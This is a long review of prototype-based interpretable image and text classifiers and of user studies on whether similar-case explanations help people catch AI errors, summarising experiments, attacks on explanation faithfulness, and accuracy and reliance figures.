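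The prototypes begin as arbitrary lists of numbers. Training adjusts them together with the embeddings, so that each training photograph has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species and no patch close to a prototype of another. At this stage a prototype is only a point in the embedding space, with no image to show a user, so a step called projection replaces it with the nearest patch embedding from a real training photograph of the same species. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the leading species is far enough ahead. Finally, training adjusts the weights once more.

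To explain a decision, the program enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. The user sees this rectangle on the new bird beside a similar rectangle on the training photograph. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the display paired the head with a prototypical head (a similarity of 6.499) and the wing with a prototypical wing (4.392).

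The loss in accuracy was small. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six base networks and compared each with an ordinary classifier built on the same base. The ProtoPNets ranged from 3.5 percentage points less accurate to 2.9 points more accurate. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on photographs cropped to the bird, although a user would then have three sets of prototypes to examine.

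### What later designs change

ProtoTree arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, and all species share the same prototypes. How strongly a prototype appears in the photograph determines which branch gets more weight.

As Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Personalized Interpretability*, PIP-Net divides each patch among the prototypes instead of measuring distances. The shares add up to one, which pushes the patch towards belonging to a single prototype. A prototype's score is its largest share in any patch. The weights are never negative, so a prototype can count for a class but never against it. PIP-Net also trains on pairs of altered copies of the same picture and learns to give matching patches to the same prototype. It has no projection step, and its display shows the ten training patches that activate a prototype most, which give a user a much better idea of what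 the prototype covers than a single patch does.

ProtoViT replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of small patches. A prototype can combine up to four patches. The network adds up their cosine similarities, so a perfect match on all four scores 4. ProtoViT keeps the projection step, which matters for an attack described below.

*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) introduces ProtoSurE, which classifies text using sentences as prototypes. In the paper's example, a hotel review's sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for positive reviews, so the sentence adds 0.87 (0.92 × 0.95) to the positive total. Sentences about service and breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The positive total is 2.02 and the negative total is 0.45, so the model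 classifies the review as positive.

But ProtoSurE is a separate model trained to copy a language model's answers, so the sum explains ProtoSurE's answers. The two models agreed 89.6% of the time on average, but only 70.2% of the time for one combination of language model and dataset. They may also reach the same answer in different ways. Wei and colleagues tested this by removing the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked as most important. On average, this lowered the language model's confidence by about 0.19, compared with at most 0.14 for sentences picked by rival methods. So ProtoSurE finds sentences that affect the language model's confidence, but the test doesn't show that the language model compares them with anything.

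*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use stored cases. It uses an image generator to make pictures that each strongly activate one internal channel of an existing image classifier. For a new image, it finds the channels that contributed most to the predicted class and shows the pictures made for them. This suits hospitals and banks that can't display their training data. However, a generated picture doesn't show a real case, so users can't look up its history. The pictures also play no part in the classifier's decision.

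### Interpretable by design?

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype networks, gives three reasons for considering ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. Chen and colleagues contrast their explanations, which the network uses during classification, with explanations that another program adds afterwards.

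The prototype scores determine the answer through a weighted sum that people can inspect. But the scores come from distances between embeddings, which are produced by the same kind of opaque network that the design was meant to improve on. Training rewards the network for naming the right species and forming tight clusters, but not for putting two patches close together only if they look alike to a person. Researchers therefore need to test whether the prototypes are meaningful.

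Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, say a test must check whether people recognise what the prototype shows, agree that the matched region of the new image shows the same thing, and can follow how the matches lead to the decision. A network could pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, it could correctly match a beak to a beak while using prototypes unrelated to the species it names.

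### Similar to the network, similar to a person

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it rates two image patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They trained ProtoPNets on the same bird photographs as Chen and colleagues and found patches that the network rated as similar but that look different to a person, and the reverse.

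To find patches that the network rated as similar but people would not, researchers started with photographs that the network had classified correctly and where it had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head prototype to a bird's head. They then searched for pixel changes that would move the match elsewhere, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. In one example, the network still named the right species but matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head.

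In a trial with 200 photographs, the search moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of them for one base network and 93.0% for another. Training the networks to resist such changes cut these figures to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

Noise of this kind has to be carefully designed, and ordinary neural networks are vulnerable to it too. The experiment shows that a high similarity score does not guarantee a visible resemblance, but it gives little evidence of how often the two fail to match in normal use.

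In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, which leaves faint traces that people hardly see, and left the other photographs alone. They then trained three ProtoPNets on the mixture. This experiment is closer to normal use, because a developer who collects images from several sources could end up with a similar mixture. Accuracy was between 80% and 82% when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, but between 45% and 50% on the original, uncompressed test photographs.

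The birds were the same in both tests, so the networks must have been using the compression traces to tell species apart. An accuracy just under 50% is about what they would get if they failed on nearly all the species they had learned from compressed photographs. The explanations didn't show this. For a compressed photograph, the display showed a patch of the bird beside a prototype that looked like it, so a user would naturally have assumed that the bird's appearance explained the match. But when Hoffmann and colleagues fed in the uncompressed version, which looks almost identical, the similarity score dropped sharply.

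Randomly compressing training photographs largely solved the problem. Accuracy was then between 74% and 78% with or without compression, and the similarity scores became more stable, though not completely. But developers can only apply this remedy if they know about the compression, and the explanations would not have revealed it. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but accept that prototypes are useful in general. They worry more about medical images than about birds, because people notice an absurd match between bird parts much more easily than one between two regions of a scan.

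People and prototype networks can also disagree about unaltered photographs. In HIVE, a study covered in the section on images, people's similarity ratings barely correlated with the networks' ratings.

### Does the rectangle show what the network used?

Even if the matched parts look alike, the display may mark the wrong pixels. The rectangle makes sense only if the embedding at each grid position describes the patch at that position. But each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring regions, so after many layers an embedding can depend on the whole photograph.

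In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much the match depends on pixels outside the rectangle. They left the pixels inside it alone and searched for changes outside it that would weaken the match. If the match depended only on what was inside the rectangle, the score would stay the same. In ProtoPNet, the score of the strongest prototype fell by 23.7% on average. In TesNet, a variant that measures similarity differently, it fell by only 3.4%.

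Because the search looks for the most damaging changes, ordinary differences in background would probably matter less. The flaw also seems fixable. Sacha and colleagues ran training images through the network a second time with everything outside the marked region hidden, and penalised the network if the match changed. They also covered random parts of the training images. With both measures, ProtoPNet's drop shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, and its accuracy barely changed (76.4% to 76.5%). The second pass made training about 40% slower. Covering random parts alone reduced the drop to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The two measures together helped much less in ProtoPool, another variant, where the drop went from 11.2% to 8.4%.

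The method of drawing the rectangle can also be wrong. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) blacked out the pixels that the display marked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. For ProtoTree's prototypes, 98% remained on average, compared with 99% after blacking out random pixels, so the display showed almost nothing about what had produced the score. A method that traces the score back through the network to individual pixels did better, leaving 78%. ProtoPNet's own display was much more informative. Blacking out the pixels it marked left 39% of the score, compared with 77% for random pixels.

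These errors can make a network look worse than it is. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a marked patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. With ProtoTree's usual display, 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matched patches in test photographs appeared to show background. With the more faithful method, both figures were 0.5%. In one example, ProtoTree seemed to be comparing only tree branches when it was also using the bird. A user who saw the branches could easily have rejected a correct answer. The difference was much smaller for ProtoPNet, partly because its photographs were cropped to the bird, which left little background to mark by mistake.

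Davoodi and colleagues show the opposite error, a prototype whose strongest activations lie on the background although the rectangle drawn around them includes part of the subject. A user would think the network was responding to the subject. For their own tests, they replaced the rectangles with outlines that follow the activations. Outlines show the similarity map more accurately, but they can't correct a map that highlights the wrong pixels, as ProtoTree's does.

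Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that such networks are not yet inherently self-explaining, which seems right for the system as a whole. The calculation from prototype scores to species is transparent, but users can't see how the network computes those scores and have to rely on a picture that may misrepresent them.

### A bird classifier with car parts

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested whether a network's prototypes need to be related to its task. They took ProtoViT networks trained on 200 bird species and changed the projection step, which normally replaces each prototype with the closest patches from a bird photograph. They used the closest patches from car photographs instead, then retrained the last layer's weights. They compared this with a simpler approach, assigning the car photographs to bird species at random and running the usual projection on them.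 The figures are accuracy on bird photographs.

| Base network | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes, closest match | Car prototypes, random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% | 68.6% |

The CaiT network lost only 1.5 percentage points. In the DeiT-Small network, the strongest evidence that one bird was a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, a similarity that scored 3.23 out of 4. Black wings matched black car doors, and blue birds matched blue bodywork.

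A plausible explanation is that the last layer can use the prototypes as landmarks. A hiker can work out a position from the distances to several landmarks, whatever kind they are. Similarly, similarity scores for 2,000 car parts give a good deal of information about where a bird's embedding lies, and the retrained weights can use that information to identify the species. The base network still does the harder task of separating the birds.

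The attack shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a network's prototypes make sense, since accuracy hardly fell when the prototypes plainly made none. Developers who report that their prototype network is as accurate as an ordinary one therefore haven't shown that its explanations are any good. The attack does not show that prototypes are meaningless in a network trained in the usual way, because someone with full access to the model had to put the cars there on purpose, and anyone shown a whole car would notice at once. It also doesn't apply to PIP-Net, which has no projection step.

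Baniecki and Biecek also worry about confirmation bias. A person shown two small patches and told that they match will look for a likeness and often find one. They note that their own interpretations of the car prototypes, such as pairing wings with doors, are guesses of this kind, and that users make the same kind of guess about prototypes that really do show birds. In further attacks, they changed a prototype network's predictions on medical images while keeping its explanations plausible.

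### Making prototypes easier to recognise

Researchers have responded mainly by making each prototype stand for one recognisable thing. A common fault is that a single prototype responds to a head in one photograph and a wing in the next, so no short description fits it. Purity measures how consistently a prototype responds to the same part. For the bird photographs, on which people have marked 15 body parts, it is calculated from the image patches that the prototype responds to most strongly, as the share that contain the part found most often among them. A purity of 1 means that all these patches contain the same part, such as a beak.

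Michalski and colleagues compared several designs with their own system, YoursProtoP, which builds on PIP-Net.

| Network | Base network | Accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 0.44 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 0.35 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 0.84 |
| YoursProtoP | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 0.90 |

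The most accurate network in the table has one of the lowest purities, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee high purity. Purity also depends heavily on the base network, since changing it raised PIP-Net's purity from 0.63 to 0.84, a larger gain than YoursProtoP then added.

YoursProtoP lets users repair a prototype that mixes two concepts. The user labels each of the prototype's strongest patches as concept A, concept B or something else. The program then copies the prototype and trains one copy on the A patches and the other on the B patches. The rest of the network stays frozen until the program briefly adjusts the affected weights at the end. The purity figure in the table comes from an automatic version, in which the program chose and labelled the patches.

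Michalski and colleagues also tested the system with 54 people recruited online, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Each group saw the ten prototypes that the program ranked as most mixed.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Splits judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between users on labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |

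The whole task took six to ten minutes on average, which is little work for a visible improvement. The first row covers only prototypes selected for being bad, so it doesn't show that nine in ten bird prototypes are mixed. Participants also judged splits they had just made, which may have made them generous. Users agreed on only half of the labels for pets, so one person's repair may still confuse another. On a set of artificial bird images, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

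The strongest recent evidence that people can recognise a network's prototypes comes from *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026). *DisParQ* trains a dictionary of 1,024 prototypes on top of DINOv2, a large vision model that learned from images without labels and is left unchanged. For each image, the system picks at most 16 prototypes and assigns every location to exactly one of them, so the marked regions never overlap. A separate code records how the part looks in that image, such as which type of wheel it is. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, a simple classifier reached 83.2% accuracy with this description and 83.4% with DINOv2's own output.

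Pardyl and colleagues asked 120 people to judge prototypes from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, a system that names its concepts in words. The participants rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than those of the other two. They also had to pick which of four regions in a new image corresponded to a prototype. They chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, where guessing would give 25%. This is a better test than a rating, because a vague feeling that some patches belong together doesn't help much in finding another. If people who didn't recognise the part guessed at random, a score of 69% means that they recognised it about 59% of the time, so in many cases a user would misread what the system had matched.

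Purity figures from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on much besides the method. PIP-Net scored 0.84 on birds in Michalski and colleagues' table but 0.47 in Pardyl and colleagues' results, where it used a different base network.

DisParQ's decisions are also harder to trace than ProtoPNet's. ProtoPNet adds up its prototype scores, so a user can read each prototype's contribution directly. DisParQ passes its description through a small transformer, so a part's contribution has to be estimated by removing the part and measuring how far the score for the predicted class falls. DisParQ also relies on codes for the parts' appearance, and removing them lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. A user may therefore see correctly that the system has found a wing without knowing what about the wing led to the predicted species.

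Recognisable prototypes would not have exposed the compression problem, because a prototype can mark the beak in every photograph while its score depends on invisible traces in the image file. Pardyl and colleagues warn that coherent-looking concepts may still encode accidental correlations in the training data. They add that anyone using their system for serious decisions would have to check its errors and biases in that setting.

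## Do similar cases help people catch AI errors in records and text?

Experiments on records and text have had mixed results on whether similar cases help people reject wrong AI advice. In a small 2023 study, people caught about twice as many of the AI's errors with similar cases as with feature-based explanations. Other studies found that similar cases made no measurable difference, or that people who saw them followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong. The results probably differ partly because researchers have used the term "example-based explanation" for displays that give quite different information.

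### Two neighbours and how the AI did on them

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that built ProtoPNet, reported the favourable result in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 26 people to think aloud while using an AI's advice. Nearly three-quarters of the participants often used machine learning tools or considered themselves experts in them.

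Half the participants used nine facts from a census record, such as age, occupation and weekly work hours, to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read an online biography and guessed which of five professions the person had. The AI in both tasks was a random forest, a small model that combines many decision trees. It was right on 80.8% of new census records and 75.4% of new biographies.

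Participants practised on five cases with feedback, then judged 16 cases alone. They then saw the same 16 in a new order with the AI's advice, eight with each kind of explanation. Chen and colleagues chose cases so that the AI was right on only 10 of the 16 (62.5%), to have enough errors to study.

The feature-based explanation showed LIME's importance scores, as bars beside the census facts or as coloured words in the biography. The example-based explanation showed the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with its true label and the AI's prediction. Someone who copied the neighbours' true labels would have scored 63% on incomes and 60% on biographies, so scoring higher required some reasoning.

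The table gives participants' accuracy. The rows that separate right from wrong advice come from adding up the counts in the paper.

| | No AI | AI with feature-based explanation | AI with two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all cases | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Income, AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Biographies, all cases | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Biographies, AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
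| Biographies, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

When shown similar cases, participants beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's 62.5%, a result called complementary performance. They did so by accepting more good advice while staying about as accurate as they had been alone where the AI was wrong. Feature-based explanations also helped people accept good advice, but roughly halved their accuracy where the AI was wrong.

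The measures from the first section also show a drawback. On biographies, RSR was 75.0% with neighbours and 41.2% with feature-based explanations, so people with neighbours kept a right answer much more often when the AI was wrong. But RAIR was 58.3% with neighbours and 72.2% with feature-based explanations, so people with neighbours also kept more of their wrong answers when the AI was right. On incomes, the differences were in the same directions but smaller (50.0% against 42.9% for RSR, 66.7% against 70.6% for RAIR). Each percentage is based on only 14 to 24 decisions.

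Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and ask readers to look at the trends instead of the p-values. Only 13 people did each task. The overall gain from neighbours over no AI was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) and borderline for incomes (p = 0.07).

The study also never showed participants the AI's advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether neighbours protected people from wrong advice or whether the feature-based explanations made them unusually vulnerable to it. Thinking aloud probably made participants more careful than people usually are with low-stakes decisions.

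### How people came to overrule the AI

Based on the recordings, Chen and colleagues describe three ways participants came to reject the AI's answer. One was having a strong opinion about the answer itself. For example, a participant who believed that truck drivers hauling private goods earn good money ignored a prediction that contradicted this. People shown neighbours could still form such opinions, because they could read the case first and look at the neighbours afterwards. Highlighting was harder to ignore because it was on the text itself. One participant complained that it made them "think less", and another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading.

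People also used what they knew about particular features to find fault with the explanation. They objected to a feature's weight when shown importance scores, and when shown neighbours, they asked whether the two people were really alike or whether a difference between them would change the outcome. For example, one participant judged that the difference between an associate's degree and a bachelor's degree could matter a good deal at a certain age.

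Participants sometimes learned what to look for from the neighbours. One rejected the AI's answer of "teacher" because the biography and both neighbours mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, and both neighbours were professors. With importance scores, participants' objections were more trivial. In a few cases where the participant and the AI had both been right, the participant disagreed with the exact weight of a feature and changed to a wrong answer, which never happened with neighbours.

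Finally, participants could see evidence that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case. When the AI had misjudged both neighbours, most participants were eager to discredit its advice. Those who already disagreed with the AI felt surer of their own answer, and those who had agreed often reconsidered. Feature-based explanations gave a weaker hint of unreliability when the scores for and against were nearly balanced, but few people noticed it.

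Chen and colleagues can't say how much each route contributed because people often used several at once, but the counts suggest that the AI's record on the neighbours mattered most.

### What the AI's record on the neighbours revealed

The table adds up both tasks. An error counts as caught if the participant gave the right answer although the AI's was wrong.

| AI's predictions for the two neighbours | Frequency when its advice was right | Frequency when its advice was wrong | Errors caught |
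|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93 of 130 | 33 of 78 | 9 of 33 |
| One right, one wrong | 37 of 130 | 22 of 78 | 5 of 22 |
| Both wrong | 0 of 130 | 23 of 78 | 20 of 23 |

When the AI had got both of the similar cases wrong, its advice on the new case was always wrong too, and participants who saw these errors nearly always reached the right answer. It makes sense that the errors were a good warning, because an AI that fails on the two most similar cases with known answers will probably fail on the new one.

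A single neighbour that the AI had misjudged did not indicate whether its advice was wrong, because this occurred in 28% of cases both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. In 33 of the 78 errors, participants were falsely reassured by two neighbours that the AI had judged correctly, and they caught only 9 of those errors.

In cases without two wrong neighbours, participants caught 14 of 55 errors (25%), compared with 16 of 78 (21%) with feature-based explanations. So most of the advantage of neighbours appeared in the 23 cases where this warning was present. Those cases were also easier, since participants working alone had been right on 15 of them, compared with 23 of the other 55. But after seeing the neighbours, participants corrected seven of their eight wrong answers in those cases, which is hard to explain by the cases being easier.

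The warning works only if the AI gets some of its stored cases wrong. Chen and colleagues took the neighbours from the training data, which a large network can fit so closely that it gets almost every neighbour right. Users of such a network would see correct predictions for both neighbours nearly every time, even when its advice was wrong. Using neighbours from data the network had not trained on would avoid this problem.

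The complementary performance also depends on the AI having been unusually inaccurate in the study. If the AI had been right as often as it was on new data, and participants had reacted to right and wrong advice as they did in the study, they would have scored about 81% on incomes and 76% on biographies with neighbours, the same as the AI alone. With feature-based explanations, they would have scored about 73% on both tasks.

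Chen and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a subject have the most to gain, because noticing two wrong predictions takes no expertise. The five participants with the lowest unaided accuracy improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with neighbours, but this is weak support because people picked for a low score tend to score higher the next time anyway.

Participants did not clearly prefer the explanation that helped them. Eleven preferred feature-based explanations, although seven of them had been more accurate with neighbours. Ten preferred neighbours and five had no preference. Several found importance scores quicker to use, and some wanted the interface to highlight the features in which a neighbour differed from the current case.

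### When similar cases mainly persuade

As the first section explained, people's accuracy can rise simply because they defer to the AI more, and similar cases may have this effect. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. The AI, a linear support vector machine, was right 87% of the time. The example-based explanation added the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data.

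| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Participants who saw similar reviews without the AI's answer did not do significantly better than guessing. Lai and Tan point out that it is hard to judge how alike two texts are, and that participants had two more reviews to read.

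Adding similar reviews to the AI's answer raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, but participants agreeing with the AI more often could explain the whole gain. A participant who always agreed with it would have scored 87%. If participants had followed right and wrong advice equally often, a rise in agreement from 66% to 77% would have been enough to produce this gain, and would also have raised their acceptance of wrong advice by 11 percentage points.

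The real participants followed right advice somewhat more often than wrong advice, but the difference was not statistically significant when they saw similar reviews. Highlighting random words also made people follow the AI more, as did telling them that the AI was only 50% accurate. Almost any extra information seems to have made the AI's answer more convincing.

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) also found that explanations persuaded users without improving their decisions. They compared rules with examples in a decision aid for people managing their own diabetes. The rules stated the threshold at which the system's advice would change, and the examples described past situations in which the advice had been right or wrong.

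Both styles seemed to persuade participants to follow the system's advice even when it was incorrect, and neither improved their performance compared with no explanation. According to *Evaluating XAI*, rules had a small advantage in understanding because they helped people identify the factor that decided the advice, but neither style taught people to predict the system's next advice. This may be because one explanation of one decision is too little to learn from.

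### When feature-based explanations did better, or nothing did

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Chen and colleagues. They ran randomised experiments on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and predicting the main type of forest in an area. People feel they know something about reoffending but little about forests. The experiments tested whether four kinds of explanation helped people understand the AI, recognise its uncertainty, and trust it when it deserved trust.

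Explanations that showed how much each feature contributed did best on these criteria in the reoffending task, but many of the explanations in the forest task met none of them. Examples did worse than feature-based explanations at encouraging appropriate reliance.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how Wang and Yin selected their examples. Each participant saw one case for which the AI predicted the same class as for the current case and one for which it predicted another class, and the AI had been right about both. Showing both classes has advantages discussed in a later section, but this selection removes the warning that worked so well with incomes and biographies, because users see only correct predictions in the examples even when the AI is wrong about the current case. Requiring one case per class may also have produced examples that were not very similar to the current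 case, making it harder to spot an AI error by comparison.

The largest recent comparison found no effect. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) recruited 288 people online to accept or reject loan applications. Participants were split among six conditions: no AI, the AI's advice alone, or the advice with one type of explanation (examples, importance scores, rules or counterfactuals). The AI was a random forest that was 83% accurate on new applications. After eight practice applications with feedback, participants judged eight more, of which the AI got five right. Those given advice saw it before they answered.

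Examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, agreement with the AI or how difficult people found the task. Counterfactuals, which looked almost identical to the examples on the screen, made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right. Neither importance scores (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met the study's strict threshold of 0.01 for an improvement in overall accuracy. With about 48 people in each condition and three wrong recommendations per person, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect of examples on overreliance.

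The display is a plausible reason for the null result. Cau and Spano's display was inspired by Chen and colleagues', but it showed only the AI's predictions for three neighbours and left out what had happened to those loans. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends approving an application and has also wrongly predicted repayment for all three neighbours. With Chen and colleagues' display, the user would see that the AI was wrong on all three, which is the strongest warning the neighbours could provide, whereas with Cau and Spano's, the user would see three more approvals that appear to support the recommendation unanimously.

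The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect than the examples. Participants agreed with the AI more often when it reported high confidence, and they found those decisions easier. An earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and other colleagues, which Cau and Spano summarise, suggests that when an AI is confident but wrong, people rely on it more if they see examples than if they see importance scores or rules.

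### AI models in place of participants

Repeating such experiments with different displays is slow and expensive, and some researchers have tried using AI models in place of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) tested this idea by giving 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, adaptations of five earlier studies with people. One of these was the income and biography experiment by Chen and colleagues.

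Each model's prompt included five solved cases and instructions to act as a participant with some technical knowledge. The model then judged 416 cases in each of three conditions: without AI advice, with the advice and importance scores, and with the advice and two neighbours. As in the original, the neighbours came with their true labels and the classifier's predictions.

Kenny and colleagues ranked the conditions by accuracy and compared each model's ranking with people's, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and -1 for the reverse. On the income task, people were most accurate with neighbours, less accurate without AI and least accurate with importance scores. Four of the 14 models had the same order, nine had a correlation of 0.5 and one had 0.87. The average was 0.67.

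This result is encouraging but less precise than it sounds. With only three conditions, half of all possible orders correlate positively with the human one. A correlation of 0.5 means that two adjacent conditions are swapped. Swapping "no AI" and "importance scores" hardly matters, because people's accuracy in those conditions differed by only half a percentage point, but if "neighbours" and "no AI" are swapped, the model failed to reproduce the main result. Repeated sampling of the same model also gave different orders in several cases, and the 95% interval was entirely above zero for only eight of the models.

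The models did so well on biographies without help that explanations could improve their answers only a little, so Kenny and colleagues based their main analysis on incomes. They also had to reconstruct the cases and explanations because the originals were unavailable, and they used an older census dataset.

Like the original study, the simulation had no condition that showed the classifier's advice without an explanation. It also measured accuracy, which doesn't show how a person reaches a decision. Still, if some models do better with neighbours, part of the benefit may come from the information on the screen and not only from how people react to highlighting. The counts of wrong neighbours also suggest this.

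Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to choose which explanations to test on people, but say they should not replace those tests. That seems right for this question, because the models were more likely to reproduce a human ranking when the difference in the human results was large, and the disputed effects of examples are mostly small or uncertain.

### How far the conflict can be explained

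The studies differed in what they let people see about the cases.

| Study | Task | Cases shown | Result with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Income, biographies | Two nearest neighbours, with true labels and the AI's predictions | More AI errors caught than with feature-based explanations |
| Lai and Tan | Fake hotel reviews | The most similar genuine review and fake review | Higher accuracy and more agreement with the AI |
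| Wang and Yin | Reoffending, forest type | One case from the predicted class and one from another, both predicted correctly | Worse reliance than with feature-based explanations |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Diabetes self-management | Past situations in which the advice proved right or wrong | Wrong advice followed, no better performance |
| Cau and Spano | Loans | Three nearest neighbours, with the AI's predictions only | No measurable effect |

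Of the five studies, only the one by Chen and colleagues showed the true answer next to the AI's prediction for the nearest cases, whether or not the AI had been right about them. It was also the only one in which people caught clearly more errors with examples than with another explanation. This fits the idea that similar cases help when they reveal where the AI fails. The diabetes study fits less well, because its examples also mentioned advice that had proved wrong, yet people still followed the system too readily.

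The display was one of several differences. Chen and colleagues' participants knew more about machine learning than most users, talked through every decision and had already judged each case. Any of these could have helped them notice a warning that an ordinary user would overlook. A proper test would give the same people the same neighbours on the same task and vary only whether they could see the AI's mistakes on those neighbours. None of the five experiments did this, so the idea remains a promising hypothesis.

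*Explanations are a Means to an End* concludes that tasks differ substantially in how much explanations can improve people's decisions. It reanalysed the sentiment experiment discussed earlier and another on deceptive text. In the deception experiment, all three explanations it examined reliably improved people's decisions.

The results rule out a general claim that examples make people more critical of AI advice than feature-based explanations do. They also give developers little reason to expect that a few similar cases, shown with only the AI's predictions, will help users catch its errors. Robert's table in the first section, by contrast, shows the three defaults but not whether the network would have predicted them.

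## Do similar images help lay people catch AI errors?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether similar images help lay people catch an AI's errors. Examples should help most with images, because almost anyone can compare two photographs at a glance. Similar images helped people reject wrong labels for mushrooms and, less clearly, for everyday objects, but people who saw them accepted more wrong labels for dog breeds and, in two studies, for birds. Nearly all of these studies date from 2020 to 2024, and their image classifiers are small by 2026 standards.

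### Two unlabelled neighbours beside a bird

In 2024, Casolin and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests. They asked 274 people to name the bird species in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species. About half were psychology students, and the rest were crowdworkers or people recruited in person at the university. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then answered again. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs (58%), but participants knew only that it was about as accurate as an average person.

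One group saw the AI's answer with no explanation. Another also saw a feature-based explanation from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to the answer. A third group saw the bird's two nearest neighbours in the training data, which ExMatchina selected. The last group saw the same two neighbours with SHAP's markings.

| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | First accuracy | Final accuracy |
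|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 59.7% | 66.9% |
| Feature-based | 33.1% | 83.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| Two neighbours | 49.0% | 79.3% | 58.1% | 65.4% |
| Neighbours with markings | 50.4% | 72.7% | 57.8% | 63.4% |

People who saw neighbours switched to the AI's answer more often both when it was right (higher RAIR) and when it was wrong (lower RSR). The two effects nearly cancel out. If a participant's first answer is right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, then seeing two neighbours instead of no explanation would gain them about 0.22 correct answers over 12 photographs through the higher RAIR and lose them about 0.29 through the lower RSR.

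The statistical support is weaker than the table suggests. Casolin and colleagues found their significant differences by pooling the two groups that saw neighbours. The pooled groups' RAIR was 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points higher than that of the feature-based group (99% confidence), and their RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 points lower than that of the group with no explanation (95% confidence). The study therefore establishes a gain in accepting good advice only over feature-based explanations, and a loss in resisting bad advice only relative to no explanation.

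These differences appeared only among participants whose first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's, and the evidence is weak when participants are split this way. If the result held up, it would be worrying, because these participants are the best placed to correct the AI.

All four groups, including the one given no explanation, achieved complementary performance, meaning their final accuracy was higher than both their own first accuracy and the AI's 58%. The result therefore can't be attributed to the explanations.

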